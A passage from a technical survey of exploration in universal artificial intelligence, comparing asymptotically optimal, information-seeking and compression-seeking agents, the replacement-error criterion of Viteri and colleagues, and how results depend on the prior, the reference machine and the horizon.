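Other agents have similar guarantees without measuring information. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable world, with no condition on the horizon. It explores because it sometimes acts on a hypothesis that predicts more reward than the real world gives, and then learns that the hypothesis is wrong. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike leaves that question open, and neither property implies the other.

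Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a guarantee for an agent that explores purely at random. The agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action instead of modeling the world. It chooses the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. Its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen tolerance ε if τ is small enough. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.0001. Because the agent never stops making random choices, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its shortfall falls to zero, as the theorem for Inq does. The guarantee also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true pattern of its own future rewards, which depends on how the agent behaves.

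An agent can come close to optimal in the long run without seeking information. Kim and Lee do not prove anything about whether seeking information would get it there faster, and they leave knowledge-seeking exploration for future work.

Speed may matter more than the guarantee. Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long, and at each step the agent must choose the less attractive of two actions. AIQI reaches the end by chance with a probability of about 10^(−86) per attempt. Inq's proof relies on the chance that Inq completes the best 20-step expedition, which the cap limits to (1/8,400)²⁰, or less than 10^(−78). BayesExp walks the whole corridor on its first attempt, once the information it expects to gain there exceeds its threshold and no other expedition looks more informative.

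### Objections to asymptotic optimality

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, but Leike and Hutter doubt that asymptotic optimality is a good standard. One reason, noted in the first section, is that an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap. Cohen and colleagues concede that even the strong version allows an agent to destroy itself on the first step.

Leike and Hutter also object that the standard demands too much exploration. BayesExp must take actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that such agents come to harm under certain assumptions. Exploring in this way also lowers an agent's reward by its own estimate, since AIXI by definition has the highest expected reward under the same prior.

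The main defence of asymptotic optimality is that the alternatives are worse. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike shows that every policy meets this criterion if all computable worlds count, because wherever another policy chooses a different action, some computable world gives reward 1 forever after the original policy's action and reward 0 after the other's. Requiring a high average reward over all worlds is more demanding, but the result depends on how the worlds are weighted. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different prior. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion he examined that is objective, achievable and nontrivial. This supports keeping the criterion but does not show that an agent that meets it is good enough.

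Asymptotic optimality is more informative in worlds where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that in these worlds, under minor conditions on the discount, an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the real world, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. So an agent can't satisfy the criterion in such worlds by ruining its prospects early on.

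Asymptotic optimality also puts no limit on how long an agent can take to approach optimal behavior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) addresses this with another combination of the Bayes-optimal policy and an exploring one. It obtains the best possible worst-case bounds on sample complexity, a measure of how much experience an agent needs before it acts nearly optimally, for a very general class of worlds. The algorithm also adapts to worlds that are easier than the worst case.

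### Adding information to reward

BayesExp and Inq use information gain to decide when to explore. A more direct approach is to add it to the reward. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, scores each plan by its expected reward plus a fixed multiple of the information it is expected to yield. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) study how much regret this causes. Their worlds have a finite number of states, and the agent starts afresh in each of K short episodes, so no trap lasts longer than an episode.

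If the reward stays the same in every episode, the information bonus shrinks too fast to compensate for errors in the agent's estimates. For example, after N tosses of a nearly fair coin, the typical error in estimating its bias is about 0.5/√N, while the next toss provides about 0.72/N bits of information about the bias. Between 100 and 10,000 tosses, the error falls by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005, but the information falls by a factor of a hundred, from 0.0072 to 0.000072 bits. If early bad luck makes the best action look worse than another, its bonus soon becomes too small to make up for the error, and the agent abandons that action for good.

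Kandemir and Çelikok construct a world with four states, two actions and two-step episodes in which this happens with probability at least 1/24. The agent's expected regret then grows in proportion to K. In their analysis, a higher exchange rate only delays the failure unless the rate grows with the number of episodes. Schmidhuber's sum of external reward and compression progress also has a fixed exchange rate, though the theorem doesn't cover compression progress.

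Standard active inference shares a further problem with Shannon-KSA. Its score includes a term for how unpredictable the next state is, and this term never goes to zero if the world is partly random. In the worst case, the term causes regret proportional to K even if the agent knows exactly how the world works.

The repaired bonus is the square root of the information gain, scaled to the range of possible values. The result is compared with Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm whose exploration bonus reflects its uncertainty about the value of each action under the current reward. The table shows how worst-case regret grows with K, leaving out constants and, except in the last cell, logarithmic factors.

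| Exploration bonus | Reward fixed throughout | Goals chosen after seeing the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain at a fixed rate | K | K |
| Square root of information gain | √K | √K |
| Uncertainty about value (Bayes-UCBVI) | √K | at least K/ln K |

When the reward is fixed, the repaired bonus has no advantage over Bayes-UCBVI, and its proven bound is somewhat worse. An agent that knows what it will be rewarded for can focus on the uncertainties that affect that reward, while one that seeks information also spends effort on uncertainties that don't.

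The comparison changes if an adversary sets a new goal before each episode after looking at the agent's data. The adversary can pick a goal for which the data happen to be misleading. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but not for one chosen this way. The information bonus covers all goals at once because it does not depend on the goal. For a million episodes (K), √K is 1,000 and K/ln K is about 72,000. In the hardest worlds with S states, however, this protection comes with regret about √S times what it would be under a fixed goal. Older methods that track uncertainty about the whole world, whatever the goal, give similar protection, so the information bonus has an advantage only over methods tied to a particular reward.

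These results identify a case in which seeking knowledge for its own sake is better for obtaining reward than seeking only the knowledge needed for the current reward. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that this case includes agents that set their own goals based on what they have observed. The results do not settle whether AIXI explores enough. Bayes-UCBVI also adds an exploration bonus, so the comparison is between two ways of encouraging exploration, and neither agent plans as AIXI does.

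## Which objective selects the most informative experience

Entropy-seeking, information-seeking and compression-seeking agents would spend their time on different things. Simulations partly show whether the best policy under each objective also collects the best evidence about the world, and proofs about these policies show more.

### Tests on a grid

Orseau et al. ran the toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as expected. According to Viteri and colleagues, Orseau et al. also showed that noise attracts Shannon-KSA, and that it attracts Square-KSA when that agent scores the whole history.

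In 2016, Aslanides compared the three agents in his browser maze, a 10 × 10 grid of tiles with one reward dispenser. Each agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put, and it senses only which of the four tiles around it are walls. For the noise test, Aslanides added a tile near the start that produces random observations and no reward. Both entropy-seekers stayed with it and did not explore the maze. KL-KSA explored normally and visited a share of the grid that Aslanides calls "respectable".

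In another test, the agents had to learn the contents of each tile separately, and KL-KSA again explored far more than the entropy-seekers. In the run that Aslanides illustrates, KL-KSA first stepped on the dispenser at step 72 and kept exploring. By step 200 it had long since visited every reachable tile but still had a little to learn, because one visit without a reward does not prove that a tile has no dispenser.

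Unexpectedly, when the agents knew that exactly one tile held a dispenser, the entropy-seekers collected clearly more reward than a Bayesian reward-maximiser, and Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why. Part of the reason may be that the dispenser is a source of noise. An agent that knows it dispenses reward with probability 0.75 still faces 0.81 bits of entropy at every step, so an entropy-seeker that finds it has a reason to stay. This would explain why the entropy-seekers collected reward at all, but not why they collected more than the reward-maximiser.

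These tests confirm what the theory predicts about noise. They can't rank the objectives in general, because the mazes are small and the programmer supplied the hypotheses. The exploration score counts visited tiles, which is a fair substitute for learning only because every tile might hide something.

### Whether one history can replace another

Viteri and colleagues propose a criterion that does not refer to any of the rival measures. If someone could use the history that policy π collected to produce, with no further access to the world, a history that looks as if policy ρ had collected it, then π has obtained all the evidence that ρ would have obtained.

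For example, suppose π tosses a coin of unknown bias while ρ watches a screen that shows random pictures in every world. Someone with the record of the tosses can simulate the pictures by rolling a die, but someone with only the pictures can't simulate the tosses, because the pictures contain no evidence about the coin.

To make this exact, write P(π, ν, t) for the probabilities of all possible t-step histories when π runs in world ν. A decoder G is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns one history into another without access to ν. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The error in replacing n steps of ρ with t steps of π is

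δ = min over G of max over ν of TV(G applied to P(π, ν, t), P(ρ, ν, n))

Statisticians call this error the deficiency. A single decoder has to work in every world, including the least favourable one. Policy π dominates ρ if, for every n, the error goes to zero as t grows, and the dominance is strict if ρ does not dominate π. A policy that dominates all others explores completely.

If the error is 0.01, someone who makes a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses at most 0.01 in expected payoff by using the decoded history instead of a real one.

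In this comparison, π may take longer than ρ, but both policies start at the beginning of the agent's life. The requirement in the KL-KSA theorem is weaker because it excludes opportunities the agent has already lost.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine shows a random colour and a digit that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns its display off. In play mode, the startup digit and colour are both random, and the display stays on. From then on, it shows another random colour and a digit that depends on which of two buttons the agent presses. In both modes, the agent alternates between looking at the display and checking whether the alarm is ringing.

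Inspection explores completely. A decoder can copy the startup answer and the alarm checks from the agent's history and generate the display's output itself, because that output follows the same rule in every world.

An agent that skips inspection can't recover the answer by waiting. However many silent checks it records, its history looks the same in the world where the alarm never rings as in a world where it rings later. A decoder must therefore answer "it will ring" with the same probability x in both worlds. It is wrong with probability x if the alarm never rings and 1 − x if it rings later, so its worst-case error is at least one half. If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest possible worst-case error is exactly (1 − s)/2.

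The objectives that depend on beliefs need a prior. Viteri and colleagues give probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first check, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. The table shows the expected scores in bits.

| Step | Shannon, inspect | Shannon, play | Information, inspect | Information, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each look at the display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
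| First alarm check | 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| Second alarm check | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.25 | 0.488 |
| Third alarm check | 0.125 | 0.293 | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| All later alarm checks | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.125 | 0.408 |
| Total | 3 | no limit | 2 | 2 |

At startup, Shannon-KSA scores the two modes equally because it expects two bits from each. In inspection mode, one bit comes from the answer and one from the random colour, while in play mode both are noise. After that, play mode scores higher at every step. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every discount between 0 and 1, the policies with the highest Shannon score are exactly those that skip inspection, and that the same holds for Square-KSA when it scores each percept separately. This failure comes from the objective itself and persists even when the agent plans further ahead, whereas the failure in the maze could have been due to the setup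 or imperfect planning.

Five other curiosity rewards fail in similar ways. Viteri and colleagues show this with the alarm example for two of them and with small worlds that have one unknown bit for the other three.

| Objective | What it rewards | What its best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Rare observations | Skip inspection, if 64 or more steps count |
| Empowerment | Influence of the agent's actions on a later observation | Skip inspection |
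| Maximum occupancy principle | Unpredictable actions and unpredictable next states | Read the unknown bit with probability 1/3 |
| State-visitation entropy | An even spread of time over states | Never read the bit |
| DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") | A set of behaviours that lead to distinguishable states | Read the bit with probability at most 1/2 |

An agent that maximises empowerment, for instance, keeps the display on because it can change the digit by pressing a different button. It gives up learning a fact about the world to keep control of a display it already understands.

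### Where information gain is indifferent

An information-seeking agent that discounts the future inspects at every discount below 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing is worth 1.27. The agent also inspects if it counts only a fixed number of steps.

Without a discount or a final step, the agent has no reason to prefer the more informative mode. The prior has an entropy of 2 bits, and the agent expects to gain all of it eventually under either mode, so every policy has the same total, including those that never inspect. The proof sketched earlier for KL-KSA assumed this kind of horizon. The theorem still holds in the alarm environment, since an agent in play mode learns to forecast everything it can still observe.

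How serious this is depends on whether one judges evidence by the worst world or by the average over worlds. After ten silent checks, an agent in play mode gives a later alarm a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If the alarm is set for the thousandth check, the agent will be confident and wrong for a long time, and however long one waits, there is a world in which it is still confident and wrong. But such worlds are so improbable under the prior that the average error goes to zero.

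Viteri and colleagues also prove that if π can replace ρ with an average error that goes to zero, and both have the same finite total information gain, then ρ can replace π in the same sense. An agent that maximizes total information gain therefore never overlooks evidence that matters on average under its own prior. If it trusts that prior, it loses nothing by skipping inspection, as long as it can wait indefinitely. Someone who doubts the prior has a reason to inspect, and even a slight discount makes the agent prefer to do so.

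### Four bits at once or three in stages

KL-KSA measures a change in belief by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As alternatives, Orseau et al. defined a Hellinger reward and an absolute reward, and Viteri and colleagues add one based on the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. In the formulas below, w is the old weight of a world and w′ is the new one. Each sum runs over all worlds.

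The example has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action determines what it will see. One option reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals the first three one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The first option strictly dominates the second.

| Reward | Formula | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Σ w′ log₂ (w′/w) | 4 | 3 |
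| Brier | Σ (w′ − w)² | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| Hellinger | Σ (√w′ − √w)² | 1.5 | 1.757 |
| Absolute | Σ \|w′ − w\| | 1.875 | 3 |

Agents that maximise the Hellinger or absolute reward choose the three bits. The absolute reward is the total change in the worlds' weights. When the agent learns one bit, the worlds it rules out lose half of the total weight and the others gain it, so the reward is 1, whether sixteen worlds remain or only two. Learning three bits in succession therefore earns 3. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the real world's weight rises by 15/16 and the others lose 15/16 between them, for a reward of 1.875. No single update can earn more than 2, so an agent that learned a thousand bits in one step would earn less than one that learned three in succession.

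The Hellinger reward has the same ceiling of 2 per update. Both rewards depend on the route by which beliefs change as well as on where they end up. The information and Brier rewards avoid this problem because their expected totals depend only on the starting and final beliefs. For the Brier reward, the expected total equals the increase in the sum of the squared weights. That sum rises from 1/16 to 1 when the agent learns everything and from 1/16 to 1/2 when it learns three bits.

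Discounting favours the immediate option, but Viteri and colleagues show that a discount factor between 0.9 and 1 is too weak to change the result for either reward.

The alarm example ranks the objectives the opposite way. Agents that maximise the Hellinger or absolute reward inspect even without a discount, while the information and Brier rewards leave all policies tied. The absolute reward totals 2 for inspection and about 1.63 for play. The Hellinger and absolute totals depend on the route, and here that dependence happens to favour inspection. The four-bit example is nevertheless the more damaging of the two, because the Hellinger and absolute agents there strictly prefer to know less, whereas an information-seeking agent in the alarm example is only indifferent.

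### When total information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues show that the difficulty with the alarm can't arise if the agent considers finitely many worlds and gives each a nonzero weight. Then a policy that strictly dominates another also has a strictly higher undiscounted total information gain. The same holds for the Brier reward and for any other reward that adds up to the expected increase of a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. If some available policy explores completely, the best policies under any of these objectives are exactly those that explore completely.

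Having finitely many worlds matters because the average error then limits the error in the worst world. If the least probable world has a weight of 0.01 and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any one world can't exceed 0.01. With infinitely many worlds, the smallest weights approach zero, so the average no longer gives a useful limit for the worst world.

Information gain also works for an infinite class if the prior has finite entropy, every world has positive weight, and the class is compact. A class is compact if every sequence of its worlds has a subsequence that approaches a world in the class. The alarm class is not compact, because machines with later and later alarms approach a faulty machine to which the agent gives no weight. This machine announces an alarm at inspection and then stays silent for ever. Waiting could never distinguish it from an honest machine without an alarm,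 so if the agent gave it any weight, total information gain would favour inspection.

An agent with a universal prior would include the faulty machine among its hypotheses. But the theorem does not cover such an agent, because the class of all computable worlds is not compact either. A sequence of computable worlds can approach one that no program computes.

Sometimes no experience is the most informative. In another example, the first action reveals one of two unknown bits, and the agent never observes anything useful again. If it reads the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for that bit and s/2 for the other. No policy makes both errors zero, and none dominates a policy with a different s. A measure of knowledge can still rank these policies, but the ranking reflects what the measure's designer cares about.

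AI systems wrote formal versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Viteri and colleagues separately verified that the formulas match the objectives earlier researchers published, which the computer check does not show.

### Compression progress with two buttons

For compression progress, Viteri and colleagues imagine an ideal compressor that always finds the shortest description of the agent's history. The agent knows everything about the world except one bit. One of two buttons reveals this bit, and the other gives a random bit. The bit the agent sees after its first press then repeats forever.

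The compressor works the same way whichever button is informative. For any policy, the possible histories also have the same average probabilities under both wirings, because an unknown bit and a random bit each come out as 0 half the time. The policy's expected compression progress therefore does not depend on the wiring. Suppose a policy that maximises this expected progress presses the left button first. If the left button is the random one, the policy is still optimal, but the agent never learns anything about the world. So for every such compressor, there is a wiring under which one of the best policies is uninformative.

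This result is weaker than the ones about surprise because it shows that one of the best policies is bad, not that all of them are. Viteri and colleagues do not claim that compression progress fails in general. Their comparison with information gain is also uneven, since they let the information-seeking agent know which button is which. Without that knowledge, it would also be indifferent between the buttons. It would consider four equally likely worlds, one for each combination of bit value and wiring, and would expect half a bit of information from either button.

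The example shows that a general-purpose compressor scores a history without regard to which possible worlds the history can distinguish. Giving the compressor the set of possible worlds might fix this, but Viteri and colleagues leave that case open. A fair test would give both agents the same background knowledge.

The total reward can also depend heavily on the language the compressor uses for its descriptions. Viteri and colleagues construct a language in which each new observation after the first adds at least one unit of reward, so every policy has an infinite total even though only one bit about the world is unknown. In a second, nearly identical language, all the reward comes from correcting the compressor's initial state.

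### An objective built from the criterion

Since each of these measures fails or ties somewhere, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the replacement errors. They list countably many short experiments that an agent could run from the start, chosen so that every possible experiment is close to one on the list. Each experiment j gets a positive weight cⱼ, and the weights add up to one. If errorⱼ(π) is the error that remains when π has unlimited time to replace experiment j, the score is

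J(π) = 1 − Σ cⱼ · errorⱼ(π)

For any set of worlds, a policy that strictly dominates another has a higher score. The score doesn't require a prior over worlds, but someone has to choose the weights, which determine which policy scores higher when neither dominates.

No algorithm can compute the score for every policy. Suppose one action reveals an unknown bit, and a policy takes this action only when a given program halts. The policy scores high if the program halts and low if it runs forever, so a general method for computing the score would also decide which programs halt, which is impossible. The same argument applies to undiscounted information gain.

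Viteri and colleagues tested objectives of this kind on a small scale by computing three-step policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds. Some sets involve noisy sensors, delays or an irreversible choice, and fifteen have randomly generated rules. Each agent was given the rules of every world in the set but not told which world was real. One objective minimises the average replacement error over all 128 three-step plans, and another minimises the maximum. The test measured the largest replacement error over all 32,768 four-step plans, which none of the agents had optimised for.

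The policy with the smallest average error did better on this test than the Brier policy in 18 of the 22 sets, with two ties and two losses. This result is less impressive because the test measures the same kind of error that the winning objective minimises. A further comparison shows that such rankings are unstable. For each set, Viteri and colleagues looked for a policy that minimised the maximum error on three-step plans while earning at least the Brier reward of the average-error policy. The new policy beat the average-error policy in 15 sets, tied in one and lost in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy could fully replace the other.

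They also counted the sets in which an agent could reproduce six reference policies, one from each method, with an error of at most 0.02.

| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

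The information and Brier policies are slightly ahead at four steps, and the error-based policies are well ahead at five. The theorem for finitely many worlds doesn't show which policy is better over so few steps, because it compares what policies learn in unlimited time.

Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after inspecting these 22 cases, and they do not claim that any of the objectives is generally superior. In an earlier benchmark, they used ten sets of worlds and fixed the success criterion in advance. The error-based approach lost to Brier on five sets, tied on five and won on none. That benchmark tested how accurately one could guess facts about the world from the history, which is a different test, so the two results do not contradict each other. Finding out whether replacement error is the better objective in practice would require fixing the test beforehand and running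 it on worlds that played no part in its design.

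## How the result depends on the prior, the hypotheses and the horizon

The comparisons so far used a given set of possible worlds, their starting weights and a horizon. Once someone has chosen these, anyone can calculate information gain from the history, but a designer cannot work out what should count as reward in the same way. Orseau therefore contrasted his agent, which only explores its world, with agents that maximise "arbitrary rewards". This contrast is convincing only if the choice of worlds, weights and horizon is less arbitrary than the choice of reward.

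### The reference machine

The weight of each possible world depends on the lengths of its programs, which depend on the reference machine. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides the possible worlds into two groups of equal weight. The answer is then worth 1 bit to KL-KSA. If another machine makes every program for a "no" world 7 bits longer and leaves the rest unchanged, the odds become 128 to 1 in favour of "yes", and the answer is worth only 0.065 bits. A 7-bit change has little effect on Solomonoff's predictor, but it can move a question from the highest in KL-KSA's ranking to the lowest.

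There is also a lot of freedom in choosing the machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some machine. Changing the machine can therefore produce any other weights that a program can approximate from below. Leike and Hutter call the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight.

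The same paper constructs a machine that leaves AIXI with no preference between policies. Suppose there are two actions and the agent has a lifetime of m steps. The machine assigns one of the first m bits of every program to each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at that step before it runs the rest of the program. Every setting of these bits has the same weight, so the percepts of the first m steps have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, and AIXI expects the same reward from every policy.

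Leike and Hutter prove this for reward, but the argument also applies to knowledge. Shannon-KSA's score depends only on the probabilities of the percepts, so it is the same for every policy. KL-KSA subtracts the average noise within the worlds, which is also the same for every policy because the switches run through all possible action sequences. If a laboratory has two levers and only one is informative, the agent considers each equally likely to be the informative one at every step, so learning how they are wired at one step doesn't help it predict how they will be wired at the next.

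Leike and Hutter concede that such a machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. They add that prediction has a similar weakness, since a predictor whose shortest relevant program exceeds m bits is not guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes.

The theorem of Orseau et al. about actions not taken gives KL-KSA a better defence. Under the four conditions given earlier, even a dogmatic prior cannot mislead the agent for ever, and the choice of reference machine affects only the order in which the agent runs its experiments. If an agent plans one step ahead and its prior has an entropy of 100 bits, it can expect to spend at most about 1,500 steps on experiments expected to yield more than 0.065 bits before it turns to the neglected one. But the order matters when running one experiment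 makes another impossible. In the earlier example of the two doors, the reference machine may determine which room the agent never sees.

### How much there is to learn

The section on KL-KSA mentioned that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, which removes the limit on the total information that the agent can expect to gain. The proof needs only a simple family of worlds. World n shows n ones and then zeros for ever. To describe n, one can state how many binary digits it has and then list them. If n has k digits, this takes about k + 2 log₂ k bits, so the world has a program of at most

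L = k + 2 log₂ k + c bits

where c is the same for every n. A world with a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L) and adds L · 2^(−L) to the entropy. There are 2^(k−1) numbers with k digits, and together they add at least

2^(k−1) · L · 2^(−L) = 2^(−c−1) · L/k² ≥ 2^(−c−1)/k

The sum of 1/k over all k is infinite, and so is the entropy. If some of the programs are shorter than L, the total is larger, because x · 2^(−x) increases as x falls, until x is below 2.

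The agent can still learn at most K(ν) bits in any one world ν, but the weights of complicated worlds shrink too slowly to offset how much there is to learn in them, so the expected information can be infinite. An agent that counts all future information equally then cannot compare its plans. For example, a plan that reveals n has infinite value, and so does a plan that reveals n and also answers a further question.

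Writing on a mailing list in *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, Ebtekar argues that expected values are relevant only where the law of large numbers applies, for instance when there are many independent samples. He would instead look at the probability of a high Kolmogorov complexity. This is a reasonable answer to the question of what the universal prior implies about our universe, but it does not help KL-KSA, which by definition maximises an expected value.

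A finite lifetime avoids the problem, because m steps with N possible percepts can provide at most m · log₂ N bits. Leike and Hutter keep the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and define both knowledge-seeking agents with a finite lifetime. The weights of Cohen and colleagues, 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) rescaled to add up to one, solve it for any lifetime. Before rescaling, the entropy is the sum of

(1+ε) · K(ν) · 2^(−εK(ν)) · 2^(−K(ν))

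over all worlds. The product K · 2^(−εK) is never more than 0.53/ε, and the weights 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most one, so the whole sum is at most 0.53 · (1+ε)/ε. Rescaling multiplies this limit by a constant, which leaves it finite.

The repair introduces a parameter, ε, whose value the theory does not determine, and Cohen and colleagues give no reason for preferring one positive value to another. Before rescaling, the limit is about 6 bits for ε = 0.1 and about 54 bits for ε = 0.01. A larger ε also favours simple worlds more strongly, so a question that separates a 100-bit world from a 110-bit one is worth 0.011 bits with the original weights but 0.006 bits with ε = 0.1.

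### One forecast, several sets of hypotheses

Two agents can make the same forecasts and still expect to learn different amounts. As the section on entropy-seeking agents showed, the entropy of a forecast is the sum of the expected information gain and the average noise within the worlds. The forecast determines this sum, but the split between information and noise depends on which worlds make up the forecast. The table shows three sets of hypotheses about ten tosses of a coin. Each set's combined forecast gives heads a probability of one half at every toss, whatever came before.

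| Hypotheses | Number | Weight of each | Expected information from ten tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The first three results fixed in advance, the rest random | 8 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| All ten results fixed in advance | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

An agent with the last set learns one bit from each toss, because the toss rules out half of the remaining sequences, while an agent with the first set learns nothing. The tosses cannot show which agent is right, because any given result has the same probability under all three sets.

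Solomonoff's prior can also be written as a mixture of either deterministic or random hypotheses, and Wood and colleagues show how to convert one form into the other. Every program that produces output on the universal machine consists of a code for a simpler machine, followed by the bits that this machine reads. Suppose a five-bit code specifies the machine that copies its input. For ten tosses, there are 1,024 programs that begin with this code, each 15 bits long, and each prints a different sequence. If every program counts as a hypothesis, these are 1,024 deterministic worlds with a weight of 2^(−15) each. If all programs with the same code count as one hypothesis, they form a single fair coin with a weight of 1/32, which gives the same forecasts.

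With one hypothesis per program, every hypothesis is deterministic, so all surprise counts as information and KL-KSA behaves exactly like Shannon-KSA, including its attraction to noise. This follows from Wood and colleagues' result and the split between information and noise. Wood and colleagues themselves study prediction and don't discuss information gain.

This division cannot continue forever if the set of hypotheses is countable. If individual infinite sequences had positive weights, the mixture would shift more and more weight to the true sequence and stop giving heads and tails equal probability. But the finer division is possible for any finite number of tosses.

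Solomonoff's model is invariant under regrouping, as Hutter notes in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, his list of publications. This invariance is an advantage for prediction. AIXI is also invariant, because the value of a policy under ξ depends only on ξ, and Shannon-KSA is invariant too. KL-KSA cannot be, because it relies entirely on the division into hypotheses to distinguish noise from other surprises.

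The natural choice is to count each computable world, including those that involve chance, as one hypothesis with weight 2^(−K(ν)). A fair coin is then a single world with a short program, and its tosses count as noise. Once the reference machine is fixed, this choice determines the hypotheses and their weights. A designer has to specify more for KL-KSA than for AIXI, because KL-KSA depends on how the forecast is divided into hypotheses, while AIXI needs only the forecast.

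### Laws and passing states

A related choice is whether the agent should learn how the world works or what is happening in it now. Belikov points out that researchers use the term "information gain" both for how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the current state of the world and for how much it changes the parameters of the agent's model. In Belikov's example, the agent throws a fair die. It cannot predict which face will come up, so every throw yields ln 6 nats, or 2.58 bits, of information about the state. An agent that seeks this kind of information can keep throwing the die forever.

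Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the die is fair or loaded so that a six comes up half the time, and it considers both equally likely.

| | Information about the face | Information about whether the die is loaded |
|---|---|---|
| First throw | 2.47 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 100 throws | about 238 bits | about 1 bit |

KL-KSA with these two hypotheses seeks only the information in the last column, so it stops seeking information from the die once it knows what kind of die it has. Belikov argues that all information-based rewards can leave an agent stuck on a toy, and that probably no change to the agent can solve this. Belikov instead proposes an environment where energy is scarce, so that the agent has to leave its toy to find food. The die example doesn't support the claim that all information-based rewards have this problem. It shows that an agent gets stuck if its hypotheses are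 about a state that keeps changing at random, but that it eventually runs out of information to gain if they are about a fixed law.

Ignoring passing states has a drawback too. An agent that values only knowledge of laws has no reason to find out where a die has rolled unless it needs the die for another experiment. Laws and states are also hard to separate in Solomonoff's framework, because a program for a deterministic world contains both the rules and the starting conditions. In Aslanides's maze, KL-KSA explores to find out which tiles hold a dispenser, and most people would call that a fact about the maze's layout, not a law.

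### Equal value for every bit

Information gain does not distinguish important facts from trivial ones. The earlier example of a table of random digits concerned entropy-seeking agents, but KL-KSA has the same preference if the digits are a permanent part of the world. Suppose a telephone directory lists 1,000 random ten-digit numbers. Each number yields 33.2 bits on a first reading and nothing on a second. The agent can read one number per step, or it can spend four steps on an experiment that it expects to yield 100 bits about a law of nature. If its horizon is 1,000 steps, it reads the whole directory and never runs the experiment.

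The universal prior adds to the imbalance because it gives a simple law a large starting weight, and the agent gains few bits from confirming something it already thought likely. Scientists, by contrast, tend to value a law more the simpler it is.

One argument for treating all bits alike is that when an ideal Bayesian forecaster learns a fact in advance, its total surprise at later percepts falls, on average, by exactly the number of bits of information the fact provides. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Its bias affects the forecast of every toss, but a forecaster who doesn't know the bias soon infers it from the tosses, with a total of 1 bit of extra surprise. An unknown binary digit in a table also adds 1 bit of surprise when the forecaster reaches it. The bias and the digit are therefore equally valuable to someone who learns perfectly and only wants to avoid surprise.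 Someone who has to bet on the first toss, or who learns slowly, has reason to care more about the bias.

Lindley's scientist avoids this difficulty by naming the quantity she wants to know before she designs the experiment. A designer could do the same for a machine. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to any continuous utility function, which assigns a value to every possible history. They say their framework covers Orseau's two entropy-seeking agents. It would also allow a utility that counts information about physics and ignores telephone numbers. Somebody would then have to decide which facts matter, the kind of decision Orseau wanted to make unnecessary. Wyeth and Hutter see the freedom to choose a utility as an advantage, because they want users to be able to specify goals.

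### Horizon and discount

The horizon affects which observations an agent makes and in what order. Suppose it can take five readings, which each take one step and yield 1 bit, and can also run one experiment, which takes ten uninterrupted steps and yields 12 bits at the end. With a lifetime of up to nine steps, it takes the readings. With ten to fourteen, it runs the experiment and uses any remaining steps for readings. With fifteen or more, it does both, in either order. If its lifetime has no end but it discounts future information, it runs the experiment first with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and starts with the readings with a factor of 0.9.

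The horizon can also determine whether the agent ever gathers the information available to it. An example is the button described in the section on KL-KSA, which the agent can press only once and which reveals 1 − 1/t bits if pressed at step t. Wyeth and Hutter use the same example with reward in place of information.

| How the agent counts the future | When it presses |
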